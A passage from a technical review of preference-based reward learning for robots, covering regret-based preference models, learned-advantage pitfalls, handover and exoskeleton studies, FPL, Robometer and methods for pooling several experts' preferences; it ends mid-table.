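Knox and colleagues give the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car starts in a safe position and speeds towards the wall but hasn't yet hit it. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. If a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape has a reward of −5 and a safe position has a value of 0, the first clip has a partial return of 0 but a regret of 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second has a partial return of −5 but a regret of −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best possible outcome. Partial return therefore favours the first clip, even though it ends with the car about to crash.

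Regret solves the 2017 problem only if people fully allow for the starting state. The fitted weights suggest that they don't, so people are still more likely to prefer the clip that starts in a better position when the driving in both is perfect. A learner that assumes people fully allow for the starting state will wrongly attribute some of its effect to the driving.

Assmus and colleagues raise a different objection, that people may not know what the best policy would achieve. SP3O instead assumes that people can roughly guess how well the current policy would do. That guess is enough for them to prefer an agent that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, even if their average distance from the goal is the same. But SP3O doesn't account for the value of the state where a clip starts. Knox and colleagues had tested a similar account, which adds the best return still to come to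 the partial return and also leaves out the starting value. Rewards learned with regret led to policies that were as good as or better than those from this account.

People may also be wrong about what will happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the reward within it plus the reward they expect afterward. Two people who both want the glass to arrive full might disagree about a fast carry because only one expects a spill. Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can still infer people's goals from such choices, whatever their beliefs.

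### Why regret is harder to compute

A learner only has to add up the scores in a clip to calculate its partial return under a candidate reward. Calculating regret also requires $V^*$, and finding $V^*$ means solving the whole task for that reward. Fitting changes the candidate reward thousands of times, so an exact method would have to solve the task again after every change.

Knox and colleagues approximate $V^*$ with *successor features*, which record how often a policy will encounter each rewarded feature in the future. Suppose a policy makes three ordinary moves from some state and then reaches the destination. If each move earns −1 and arrival earns 50, the policy's value from that state is 47. If the learner changes the reward for a move to −2, it can calculate the new value, 44, without simulating anything again. The researchers computed successor features for a collection of policies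 and used roughly the highest value in the collection as $V^*$.

This works only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features (the delivery game has six) and the collection includes reasonably good policies. Fitting was also slower and less stable than with partial return. Contrastive Preference Learning avoids the calculation.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, a method that assumes they judge by partial return learns an approximation of the advantage and treats it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) found that this mistake is less harmful than it sounds.

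Using the exact advantage as the reward does no harm to the final policy. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so the highest achievable total from any state is 0. A policy reaches it by always taking the best action, which is also optimal under the true reward. The advantage also makes learning easier, because a mistake lowers the reward immediately instead of many steps later. In tests on small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. This may help explain why methods based on partial return have worked so well.

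The danger comes from errors in the estimate. Suppose the learned score is 0.3 for driving to a neighbouring cell and −0.1 for driving back. Each round trip then earns 0.2, so without discounting the van earns more by going back and forth forever than by making its delivery. If every round trip has a negative total, the policy will learn to end the run, even in tasks where it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues compared this use of the scores with simply taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best round trip correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding steps worth 0 after the end of a run, as in the delivery study, brought the highest score in each state closer to 0 and reduced, but didn't eliminate, the bias towards or against ending the run.

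### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the delivery game. They taught all participants the reward and compared each experimental group with a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
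|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught them in the delivery game, then asked about a spaceship game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

Displaying the numbers is impractical in real use because it requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. Training people or rewording the question avoids this problem. However, the statistical tests compare individual answers, and with only nine or ten people per group, a few unusual participants could account for much of a difference between groups.

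Answers that fit the model better usually led to better policies. The exception was training people to use partial return in the delivery game itself. Their answers followed the model more closely, but the rewards learned from them were worse than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. This is a good reason to train people to use regret instead, where they are able to.

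### How the questioning shapes the answer

All these experiments gave people a reward and studied how they turned it into answers. Outside the laboratory, people may have no settled reward. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. If the form of the question can reverse a ranking, more comparisons won't necessarily bring a learner closer to what the person wants.

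The rewording experiment is direct evidence of such framing in a control task. Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge outcomes, including luck, but the answers moved significantly towards regret. Designers therefore need to test a question's wording before relying on it.

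Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately collect answers to both kinds of question. Researchers could then learn from judgments of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgments of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

People also answer differently when they think a machine will learn from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which participants sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach a system the norms they wanted it to have. Those experiments did not involve control tasks, but someone training a robot might similarly reject a clip in which it carries an object quickly and successfully, in order to discourage haste.

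Earlier questions may also influence later answers. The delivery study showed its pairs in random order, which spreads any such effect across the pairs but doesn't remove it from a person's answers.

Fatigue may explain why training in regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game. These participants had to learn a demanding calculation and then a new set of rules, and they reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those trained in partial return. The training also had less room to improve answers, because the control group's already fitted regret fairly well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained participants already seem to do something close to that.

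## Robots taught by the people who use them

In the delivery study, the researchers taught participants a reward and then checked their answers against it. People who use a robot normally have no formula for what they want. They know whether a bottle arrived smoothly in their hand or whether a step felt comfortable, and sometimes nobody else can judge this for them. They also won't answer thousands of questions, so the systems in this section tune only a few numbers, combine comparisons with other feedback, or get most of their comparisons without asking anyone.

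### Handing over a bottle

Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, wanted a robot arm to hand a water bottle to someone sitting, walking or running past. (The 2017 survey lists this work under 2015.) They designed most of the controller by hand and left seven numbers to learn. One sets how close the person's hand must be before the arm moves towards it, and another sets how close it must be before the arm predicts the hand's path instead of relying on the camera. Four set how stiffly the arm resists being pushed or twisted, and the last sets how the grip changes with the load on the fingers. The camera measures the speed of the approaching hand, and the policy chooses the seven numbers based on that speed.

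After a handover, the person can say whether it was better than the previous one, score it from 1 to 10, or do both. The method finds the rewards $R$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \log \Phi\!\left(\frac{R_i^+ - R_i^-}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_p}\right) + \frac{1}{2\sigma_r^2}\sum_j \big(\text{score}_j - R_j\big)^2 + R^\top K^{-1} R.$$

The first term covers the comparisons, with noise level $\sigma_p$, and the second covers the scores, with noise level $\sigma_r$. The third term keeps rewards similar for similar settings and hand speeds. Suppose a person scores two handovers 6 each but says the second was better. If the errors in scores and in comparisons both have a standard deviation of one point, the first two terms give rewards of 5.6 and 6.4. The comparison separates the tied handovers, and the scores show that both were middling, which comparing them could not show.

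The fitted reward can then rate many settings the robot has never tried, so the policy can improve with fewer physical handovers. In preliminary experiments, the robot learned to hand over the bottle naturally and adapt to the person's movement. Wirth and colleagues report that mixing comparisons with scores improved performance, but they wanted more experiments with people before concluding how to combine the two. The robot also learns only seven numbers, so it is limited to the style of handover the researchers designed.

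In the more recent *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on demonstrations of 1,000 handovers between people and added preference learning. In user studies, handovers were faster and more comfortable when the robot adjusted to a moving receiver than when it assumed the receiver was standing still. We can't tell from this comparison how much the preference learning added to the demonstrations.

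### Correcting a household robot

The household arm in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, the source of the glass example, learns from improvements to its own proposals. For each task, the robot plans several movements, ranks them by its current utility function and shows them in a simulator, so nobody has to stand next to a badly planned knife movement. The user can then respond in one of two ways:

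- *Re-ranking.* The user watches the movements in order on a touch screen and clicks the first one that is better than the robot's top choice. For an egg carton, this might be the movement that keeps the eggs upright and close to the table.
- *Correcting a waypoint.* The user moves one point along the path. On the Baxter robot, the arm becomes almost weightless when the user holds its wrist, so the user can push it into place. The PR2 robot can't do this, so the user drags the point on a screen.

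Either way, the robot learns that the user's version is better than its own and updates the weights of its utility function. The user doesn't have to demonstrate a perfect movement, which is hard with a seven-jointed arm because a demonstration must specify the whole arm's position at every moment.

Jain and colleagues prove that the method's average regret per task, measured by the user's true scores, shrinks at the same rate as with perfect demonstrations, as long as the user's changes are improvements on average. The method can still need more rounds, because the robot learns less from a small improvement than from a perfect example.

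They tested the system on 35 household tasks with the PR2 and 16 supermarket checkout tasks with the Baxter. Users could train the robots in a few minutes with a few pieces of feedback, and what the robots learned carried over to new tasks. Much of this efficiency comes from hand-designed features that describe how the carried object relates to the things and people around it. The robots can't learn a preference about something these features leave out, however many corrections the user gives.

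### Walking in an exoskeleton

Only the wearer of an exoskeleton knows whether its gait is comfortable. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, worked with Atalante, a motorised frame that moves the legs of people who can't walk unaided. They also measured how much energy the wearers used, but couldn't infer their preferences from it because the machine does the walking.

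In the main experiment, three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits that differed only in step length, from 8 to 18 centimetres. After each gait, the wearer compared it only with the previous one, saying whether it was better or worse, because people had trouble remembering more than two. The wearer could also ask for a longer or shorter step. Afterwards, each wearer ranked the gaits with the highest, average and lowest predicted utility, without knowing which was which. All three wearers' rankings matched the predictions. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 216.

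That method keeps an estimate for every possible gait. With six settings and ten values for each, there would be a million gaits, and a table of how their utilities are related would have a trillion entries. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, avoided this by considering only a small set of gaits at a time. Each round works as follows:

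1. Draw a line in a random direction through the space of gaits, passing through the gait that currently looks best.
2. Estimate the utility of evenly spaced gaits on this line and of every gait that the wearer has already tried or suggested. The estimate assumes that similar gaits have similar utilities.
3. Draw one plausible utility function from the estimate, and let the wearer walk with the gait that scores highest on it.
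4. Ask whether this gait was better than the previous one, and whether the wearer would change anything.
5. Record the answer and treat any suggested gait as preferred to the one just tried.

With ten points per line, the thirtieth round involves at most 68 gaits, so the table has fewer than 5,000 entries. Step 3 balances trying new gaits against repeating good ones. Suppose a well-tested gait has an estimated utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a less-tested one has 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the errors are independent, the less-tested gait has the higher drawn utility about 31% of the time.

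Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials in about an hour, giving at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. The gait settings were step length, duration, width and height, and two pelvis angles. The researchers then had each wearer compare their predicted best gait with four random ones, without telling them that the learning phase was over. Four wearers preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once, making 20 of 24 comparisons in its favor.

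This is a good result for an hour of walking, but a random gait is a weak baseline. A stronger test would compare the learned gait with one a trained operator chose for the wearer. The study also included no one with paraplegia, and Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences of people with paraplegia probably differ from those of able-bodied wearers.

The researchers also looked for a formula that could replace the questions. They fitted a standard measure of walking stability to five wearers' answers and used it to predict the sixth's, repeating this for each wearer. It correctly predicted between 62.5% and 100% of the answers for five of them. The other wearer preferred a different kind of stability, and the measure predicted only 12.5% of that person's answers, so the researchers would still have needed to ask wearers what they preferred.

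### Naming the qualities to compare

A single answer about comfort is enough when the wearer feels one overall difference. A single overall judgment works less well when a robot plates a slice of toast, because one attempt may use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers it safely with the gripper's fingers. Torne and colleagues found that people struggle to say which attempt is better overall. In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), the annotator instead compares videos of the two attempts on several named qualities, such as hygiene, speed and quality of plating.

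The reward model is a vision-language model that takes the name of a quality as part of its input. For a quality $l$, the score of a run is

$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_i g(o_{1:i}, l),$$

where $o_{1:i}$ is everything the cameras have recorded up to moment $i$. Because the model sees this history, it can take account of something that happened earlier, such as whether the robot used the spatula. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with one term for each quality on which the annotator expressed a preference. Since the qualities are ordinary words, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing.

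FPL keeps the scores separate, rescales them so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation better, and trains the policy to reproduce each recorded run when given that run's scores. A clean but slow run might have the label "hygiene 1.2, speed −0.8". At test time, the user asks for high scores on the qualities that matter. The robot can also collect new runs for another round of comparisons. In the folding task, annotators first focused on whether each fold happened, and later on wrinkles and alignment.

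The tests on a real robot arm used 239 to 325 pairs of runs per task. The table shows success rates from about 20 attempts per task and method.

| Method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Put cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Also imitate successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
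| One overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The fourth row is the most important comparison. Judging five qualities of one pair takes longer than giving one overall answer, although each answer takes less time because the annotator watches the videos only once. The researchers therefore collected many more pairs for the single-preference method, 1,492 for the toast task compared with 295 for FPL. Labeling these pairs took more human time than FPL did, but the success rate was only 10%.

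The bowl task makes FPL's lead look slightly larger than it should, because one overall preference can't express which of three bowls the user wants this time. Without that task, FPL still averages 73%, compared with 40% for the next-best method.

The "freeform" part of the method has less evidence. The researchers chose the qualities in advance for three of the four tasks. Annotators named their own only in the toast task, where they used 41 different labels that fell into six topics. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence that separate answers are useful, regardless of who chooses the questions.

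FPL partly solves the 2017 problem of incomparable runs. If one run is faster and another cleaner, the annotator can record both judgments, and the user decides how much each quality matters when the robot is working. In a simulated task, the recordings showed the robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy took 253 steps, compared with 392 for a policy trained on a larger number of overall preferences. However, users still have to pick target scores, and the policy accepts only a fixed set of qualities.

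### A reward model for many robots

FPL starts over with new comparisons for every task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one reward model to judge many tasks on many robots. Its training data contain over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and many failed attempts. Given a video and an instruction such as "put the marker in the holder", Robometer estimates how much of the task is complete after each frame.

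For a successful recording, the training target is simple: frame 3 of 8 counts as 3/8 complete. A failed attempt has no such scale, since the robot may carry the marker almost to the holder and then drop it. But we can still say that the failure was worse than a success. The researchers generated comparisons like this automatically, in three ways:

- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task, and greater recorded progress beats less.
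- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A video played forwards beats a version in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

No person answers any of these comparisons. The comparisons also affect the reward less directly than in the Bradley-Terry model, because Robometer has a separate output that predicts the winner from both videos. Training this output affects the progress estimate through the network the two share.

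To measure what the comparisons add, the researchers had versions of the model rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes that were not in the training data. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.31 with progress training alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well. If there are no ties, these figures correspond to 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs in the right order. The best earlier model, RoboReward, scored 0.50.

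The model also helped a real robot arm learn, starting from a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, the arm succeeded in 85% of 20 test attempts at a one-stage task, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the figures were 70% and 20%. Liang and colleagues report a 2.5-fold improvement over RoboReward, which is the average of the two tasks' ratios. Averaging the success rates first gives 78% against 38%, or about twofold. RoboReward often gave the full reward for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the arm to repeat the mistake.

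Robometer can't detect contact forces or a weak grip until something visibly goes wrong, and it may miss kinds of failure that are rare in its training data. It also evaluates only whether the robot completes the instruction. That is enough for a task involving a marker and a holder, but it can't distinguish a wearer's comfortable gait from an uncomfortable one or account for a particular user's preference to wait longer for a clean slice of toast.

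### Turning interventions into comparisons

Comparing runs afterwards is a poor way to teach a car not to crash. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) instead lets a person take over during simulated driving and turns each takeover into comparisons. Every second, the system predicts the car's path over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and draws this path on the screen. If the path leads into another car or off the road, the person takes the controls.

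The takeover gives the learner a pair of actions, with the person's action preferred to the car's. The method applies this preference to the current state and to the first $L$ predicted states. Its loss has the same form as Contrastive Preference Learning's loss for one-step segments. This lets the car learn about dangerous states without entering them, which matters because a careful supervisor takes over before the car reaches them.

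However, the right correction now may be wrong later. Steering left avoids the car ahead, but still steering left a second later may take the car off the road. The best setting for driving was $L = 4$, or 0.4 seconds. Cai and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall against the person is of the order

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error left after training, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how wrong the reused corrections are, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the states in the comparisons differ from those the car will visit. A larger $L$ increases the second error and reduces the third.

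With a real person supervising, the car reached its destination in 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps of training, and the person controlled 2,900 of those steps. The best other method succeeded in 46% of test drives and needed 4,900 steps of human control. A car trained only to imitate 20,000 steps of human driving never reached the destination.

The method also imitates what the person does after taking over. In tests with a simulated expert, the two kinds of learning worked much better together:

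| What the policy learns from | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation and comparisons | 81% |
| Imitation only | 42% |
| Comparisons only | 4% |

The low figure for comparisons alone fits the weakness of direct methods described earlier, which is that the policy can drift towards actions nobody has compared. Imitation keeps the policy close to what the person did. All these experiments took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the person always knows the right correction.

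### When other feedback is worth more than a comparison

Comparisons are most useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. For example, an exoskeleton wearer can't demonstrate a comfortable gait to the machine that moves their legs. But a comparison provides at most one bit of information, so other feedback is often more useful when the user can give it.

Demonstrations help most at the start, before the robot has produced anything worth comparing. FPL's table-setting, toast and folding tasks each began with 100 to 148 demonstrations. Imitating them alone gave the low success rates in the first row of FPL's table, so most of the improvement came later.

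Jain and colleagues identify two situations in which corrections help. If all the robot's best proposals are bad but in the right order, re-ranking can't teach it anything, whereas moving one waypoint creates a better option. If the top proposal is good apart from one small error, a correction shows exactly where the error is.

The exoskeleton studies treat a suggestion as one more comparison, and suggestions sped up learning in simulation. But the wearer has felt only one of the two gaits and is imagining the other, so a suggestion is probably less reliable than an ordinary comparison. The 2019 method therefore lets researchers give suggestions less weight. Suggestions also require settings that the wearer understands, which is partly why the 2020 study used step length and similar quantities instead of joint commands.

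Interventions are most useful when a mistake would be dangerous, because they provide a better action at the moment it is needed. They reveal much less about driving style. A supervisor who lets a self-driving car continue may like its driving or may only think that it won't crash. Asking the supervisor to compare two safe drives would help show which is true.

Simple yes-or-no questions can work when there are many recordings to label. For *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) showed annotators the view from a moving robot and asked whether it could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. Annotators could keep the same answers from frame to frame until the scene changed, which helped them label about 107,000 frames of existing recordings. The method turns the answers into a ranking of possible movements and fits a reward to it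 with the Plackett-Luce model. Annotators did not rank the movements themselves. Most of the ranking comes from a formula that assumes that, apart from the effect of the answers, movements closer to the recorded one are better. On a wheeled robot in unfamiliar places, policies trained this way had a success rate at least 33% higher than other camera-based methods.

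## Combining the preferences of several experts

A robot arm in a shared kitchen has more than one user. Suppose 60% of them slightly prefer it to move fast and 40% strongly prefer it to be gentle. On a scale from 0 to 10, they would rate the two ways of moving like this:

| Users | Fast | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 5 |
| 40% | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 4.0 | 6.6 |

If everyone answers truthfully, fast wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers puts fast ahead by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, so the trained policy always moves fast. Adding up the utilities would favour gentle by a wide margin, but the comparisons don't record how much each user cares.

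Users' mistakes can reveal something about how much they care. If users err as the Bradley-Terry model describes, the first group picks fast only 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so users choose gentle in 56% of the pooled comparisons. But a user who cares little and answers carefully looks the same as one who cares a lot.

### What a pooled model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study answers that depend on something the model can't see, such as who gave them. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited answers of this kind ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average rate at which each option beats the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give any option any utility. Neither assumption holds exactly in robot learning, where the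 policy determines which runs people see and one network scores them all, so the result is only approximate there.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two options, but with more, the ranking of any two can depend on which others people compare them with. Suppose the arm can also move gently with a pointless pause halfway. The first group ranks this third option last, and the second ranks it between gentle and fast.

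| Option | Beats fast | Beats gentle | Beats gentle with a pause | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Gentle with a pause | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Gentle now ranks first, although nobody has changed their preference between fast and gentle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is the average of the percentiles at which people rank it. A strong dislike therefore counts for more than a mild one only if the person ranks other options between the two being compared. In robot learning, that depends on which runs the policy happened to produce.

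The Borda count agrees with average utility here, but it doesn't always. Suppose the first group rated fast 10, gentle 1 and the pause 0, and the second rated them 0, 2 and 1. Fast would then win both the majority vote and the average (6 against 1.4 for gentle). The experts' answers would be the same as in the table, so the model would still put gentle first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. In the kitchen example, if the 60% rated fast 9 and gentle 1, and the 40% rated them 5 and 6, their truthful answers would be the same as before, but fast would now have the higher average, 7.4 to 3.0. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility if the differences between people act like independent random noise of the same kind on every option.

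Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the first group claims to prefer the pause to plain gentle movement, gentle's count drops to 40%, the pause's rises to 50%, and fast wins with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of utilities for each option, for example a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

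In a synthetic test, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. Above that, it was either double the number or zero, with equal probability. The average utility always rises with the number, but the Borda count falls by about half at 0.8, and an ordinary model's utilities followed the Borda count. The new method correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide range of utilities. A designer can tell from a wide range that something is missing, but not whether people disagree or just find the option hard to judge.

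### Experts who err and experts who disagree

Suppose one user contradicts the pooled model on 40% of questions. If the user is careless, they will often contradict themselves when shown the same pair again, and a model fitted to half of their answers won't predict the other half any better than the pooled model does. If they want something different from the other users, their disagreements will follow a pattern that a model fitted only to their answers can learn. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who gave each answer and enough answers from each person.

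It fails when mistakes are consistent. A user who wrongly believes, because of the camera angle, that the fast arm nearly hits the laptop will reject fast runs as reliably as a user who dislikes speed. More comparisons of the same clips wouldn't help, as with the claw that only seemed to grasp.

Several methods assume that all the experts have the same goal. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, train one reward model and limit how much inconsistent answers can change it. One network turns each step into a bell curve over hidden features, and a second turns a sample from that curve into a reward. A strong penalty keeps every curve close to the same standard one, which narrows the range of rewards. The system averages several such models and gives more weight to those whose curves differ more from the standard one, on the theory that a model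 with no useful information stays close to it.

They tested this with 100 simulated annotators who differed in randomness, short-sightedness, mistakes and willingness to call a tie. On Walker, PEBBLE's return fell from about 1,000 with a perfect teacher to roughly half that with these annotators, and the new method recovered almost all of the loss. On Cheetah, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 to 100 increased the return from around 200 to 400 to nearly 600. But all 100 annotators judged by the same true reward, so the experiment tested diverse errors rather than diverse preferences, despite the paper's title.

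Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, combine several people's answers to each question before training the reward model. They estimate how reliable each person is and assume that most people share an idea of good behaviour. They tested the aggregation on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15. If seven people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, even a simple majority vote is right 87% of the time. However, seven answers to different questions would carry up to 0.83 bits in total, compared with about 0.45 bits for the majority's answer to one question. Repeating a question is therefore useful mainly for finding out who is reliable.

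Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn each expert's reliability without repeating any questions. Expert $k$ has a trust value $\alpha_k$, and

$$P_k(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\alpha_k [R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)]\big)}.$$

An expert with a trust of 1 follows the usual Bradley-Terry model, one with a trust of 0 answers at random, and one with a trust of −1 tends to prefer the worse run. Once the learner has identified an expert as consistently wrong, it can reverse that expert's answers and learn as much from them as from answers that are consistently right.

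The predictions depend only on the product of trust and reward, so reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves them unchanged. The experts' answers alone therefore can't show which side is wrong. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero, so that the larger side determines the first update. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction in 200 synthetic runs.

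| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 opposed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, starting at zero worked in about 99% of runs whenever reliable experts outnumbered opposed ones. In full training with three reliable experts and one opposed, the policy succeeded about 85% of the time on Sweep Into. RIME, which filters individual labels, succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. In a small test on Walker with 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random experts with an opposed one raised the return from 263 to 533.

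These results are convincing for simulated saboteurs, but in the shared kitchen the method could do harm. It would assign negative trust to the users who want a gentle arm and count each of their votes for gentle as a vote for fast. Ordinary pooling at least records that 40% disagree. Hosseini and colleagues warn about this, and say that reversing answers is appropriate only when everyone has the same underlying objective.

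### Choosing which expert to ask

An expert may also be reliable on some questions and not on others. One kitchen user may know which glasses break easily, while another knows what distance from the laptop is safe. Daniels-Koch and Freedman studied such specialised expertise in 2022 by extending PEBBLE. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Daniels-Koch and Freedman specified each simulated teacher's expertise in advance and left estimating it from the teacher's answers as a separate problem.

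A learner with information about each teacher's strengths can also choose which teacher to query. The method of Barnett and colleagues (2023) chooses the teacher whose answer has the highest expected value. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, all teachers share one reward and differ only in a known rationality coefficient, which works like a positive trust value.

A less reliable teacher is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the learner knows that gentle is better than fast but not whether the utility gap is 0.5 or 2. A teacher with a coefficient of 10 picks gentle more than 99% of the time in both cases, so the learner finds out almost nothing about the size of the gap. A teacher with a coefficient of 1 picks it 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, which gives about 20 times as much information. When the learner doesn't know which option is better, the more reliable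 teacher is more useful. Freedman and colleagues (2026) also infer the teachers' characteristics instead of assuming them.

This works only if the teachers share a goal. If they don't, choosing whom to ask also affects whose preferences the robot learns.

### Learning more than one reward

When experts want different things, a system can learn several reward functions. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) assume that each answer comes from one of a few reward functions, mixed in unknown proportions. They ask people to rank several options and model the rankings with a mixture of Plackett-Luce models.

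Rankings can reveal the groups when separate comparisons hide them. Suppose half the users want the arm to move as fast as possible and half as slowly as possible. If nobody records who answered, every pair of speeds splits 50:50, just as it would if everyone had answered at random. But when users rank a slow, a medium and a fast run, medium always comes second, whereas random answers would put it there a third of the time.

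A mixture has a fixed number of types. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead represents each user as a point in a continuous space. One network estimates a hidden variable $z$ from a user's past answers, and the reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. The model can then apply what it learns from one user to similar users without giving them identical rewards. But the estimate of $z$ is unreliable when a user has given few answers.

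### PREC: a few policies for many users

If every user has a separate policy, somebody also has to check them all. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Their method, PREC, learns $K$ policies, where $K$ is a small number that the manufacturer chooses.

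PREC uses a simpler kind of feedback than comparisons: each user labels single segments as good or bad. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network on everyone's recordings, without the labels, to predict how each action changes the state. Keep the features it has learned fixed from then on.
2. Give each of the $K$ groups its own reward model on top of these features, and assign each user to the group whose reward best explains that user's labels.
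3. Retrain each group's reward on its members' labels. Labels from everyone else count too, but with a weight of only 0.05. Repeat steps 2 and 3 eight times.
4. Use each reward to score all the recorded steps, and train one policy per group offline.

Step 2 measures how well a group fits a user by multiplying the probabilities that the group's reward assigns to the user's labels. Suppose one group's reward assigns each of ten labels a probability of 0.7 and another's assigns each 0.5. The first group fits $(0.7/0.5)^{10} \approx 29$ times as well, so if both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to the first is 97%. Sorting users into groups therefore takes far fewer labels than learning a reward for each user.

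The small weight in step 3 stops a tiny group from overfitting, but it also pulls minorities towards everyone else. With 30 users who label equally often, outsiders supply about 31% of the total weight for a group of three, compared with 7% for a group of twelve. Kim and colleagues prove that repeating steps 2 and 3 never worsens the method's objective if each update succeeds, though this doesn't guarantee that the method finds the best grouping.

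The tests of PREC used four simulated bodies and 30 scripted users. Each user had their own weights for three qualities, such as stability, steady direction and keeping to a target speed, and labelled a segment good if its weighted score was above 0.5. The segments came from D4RL recordings of random, medium-skill and expert policies.

The first test measured how well the groups matched the users' true weights, with 50 labels per user. A silhouette score of 1 means perfectly separated groups, and 0 means that users are on average no closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

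| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
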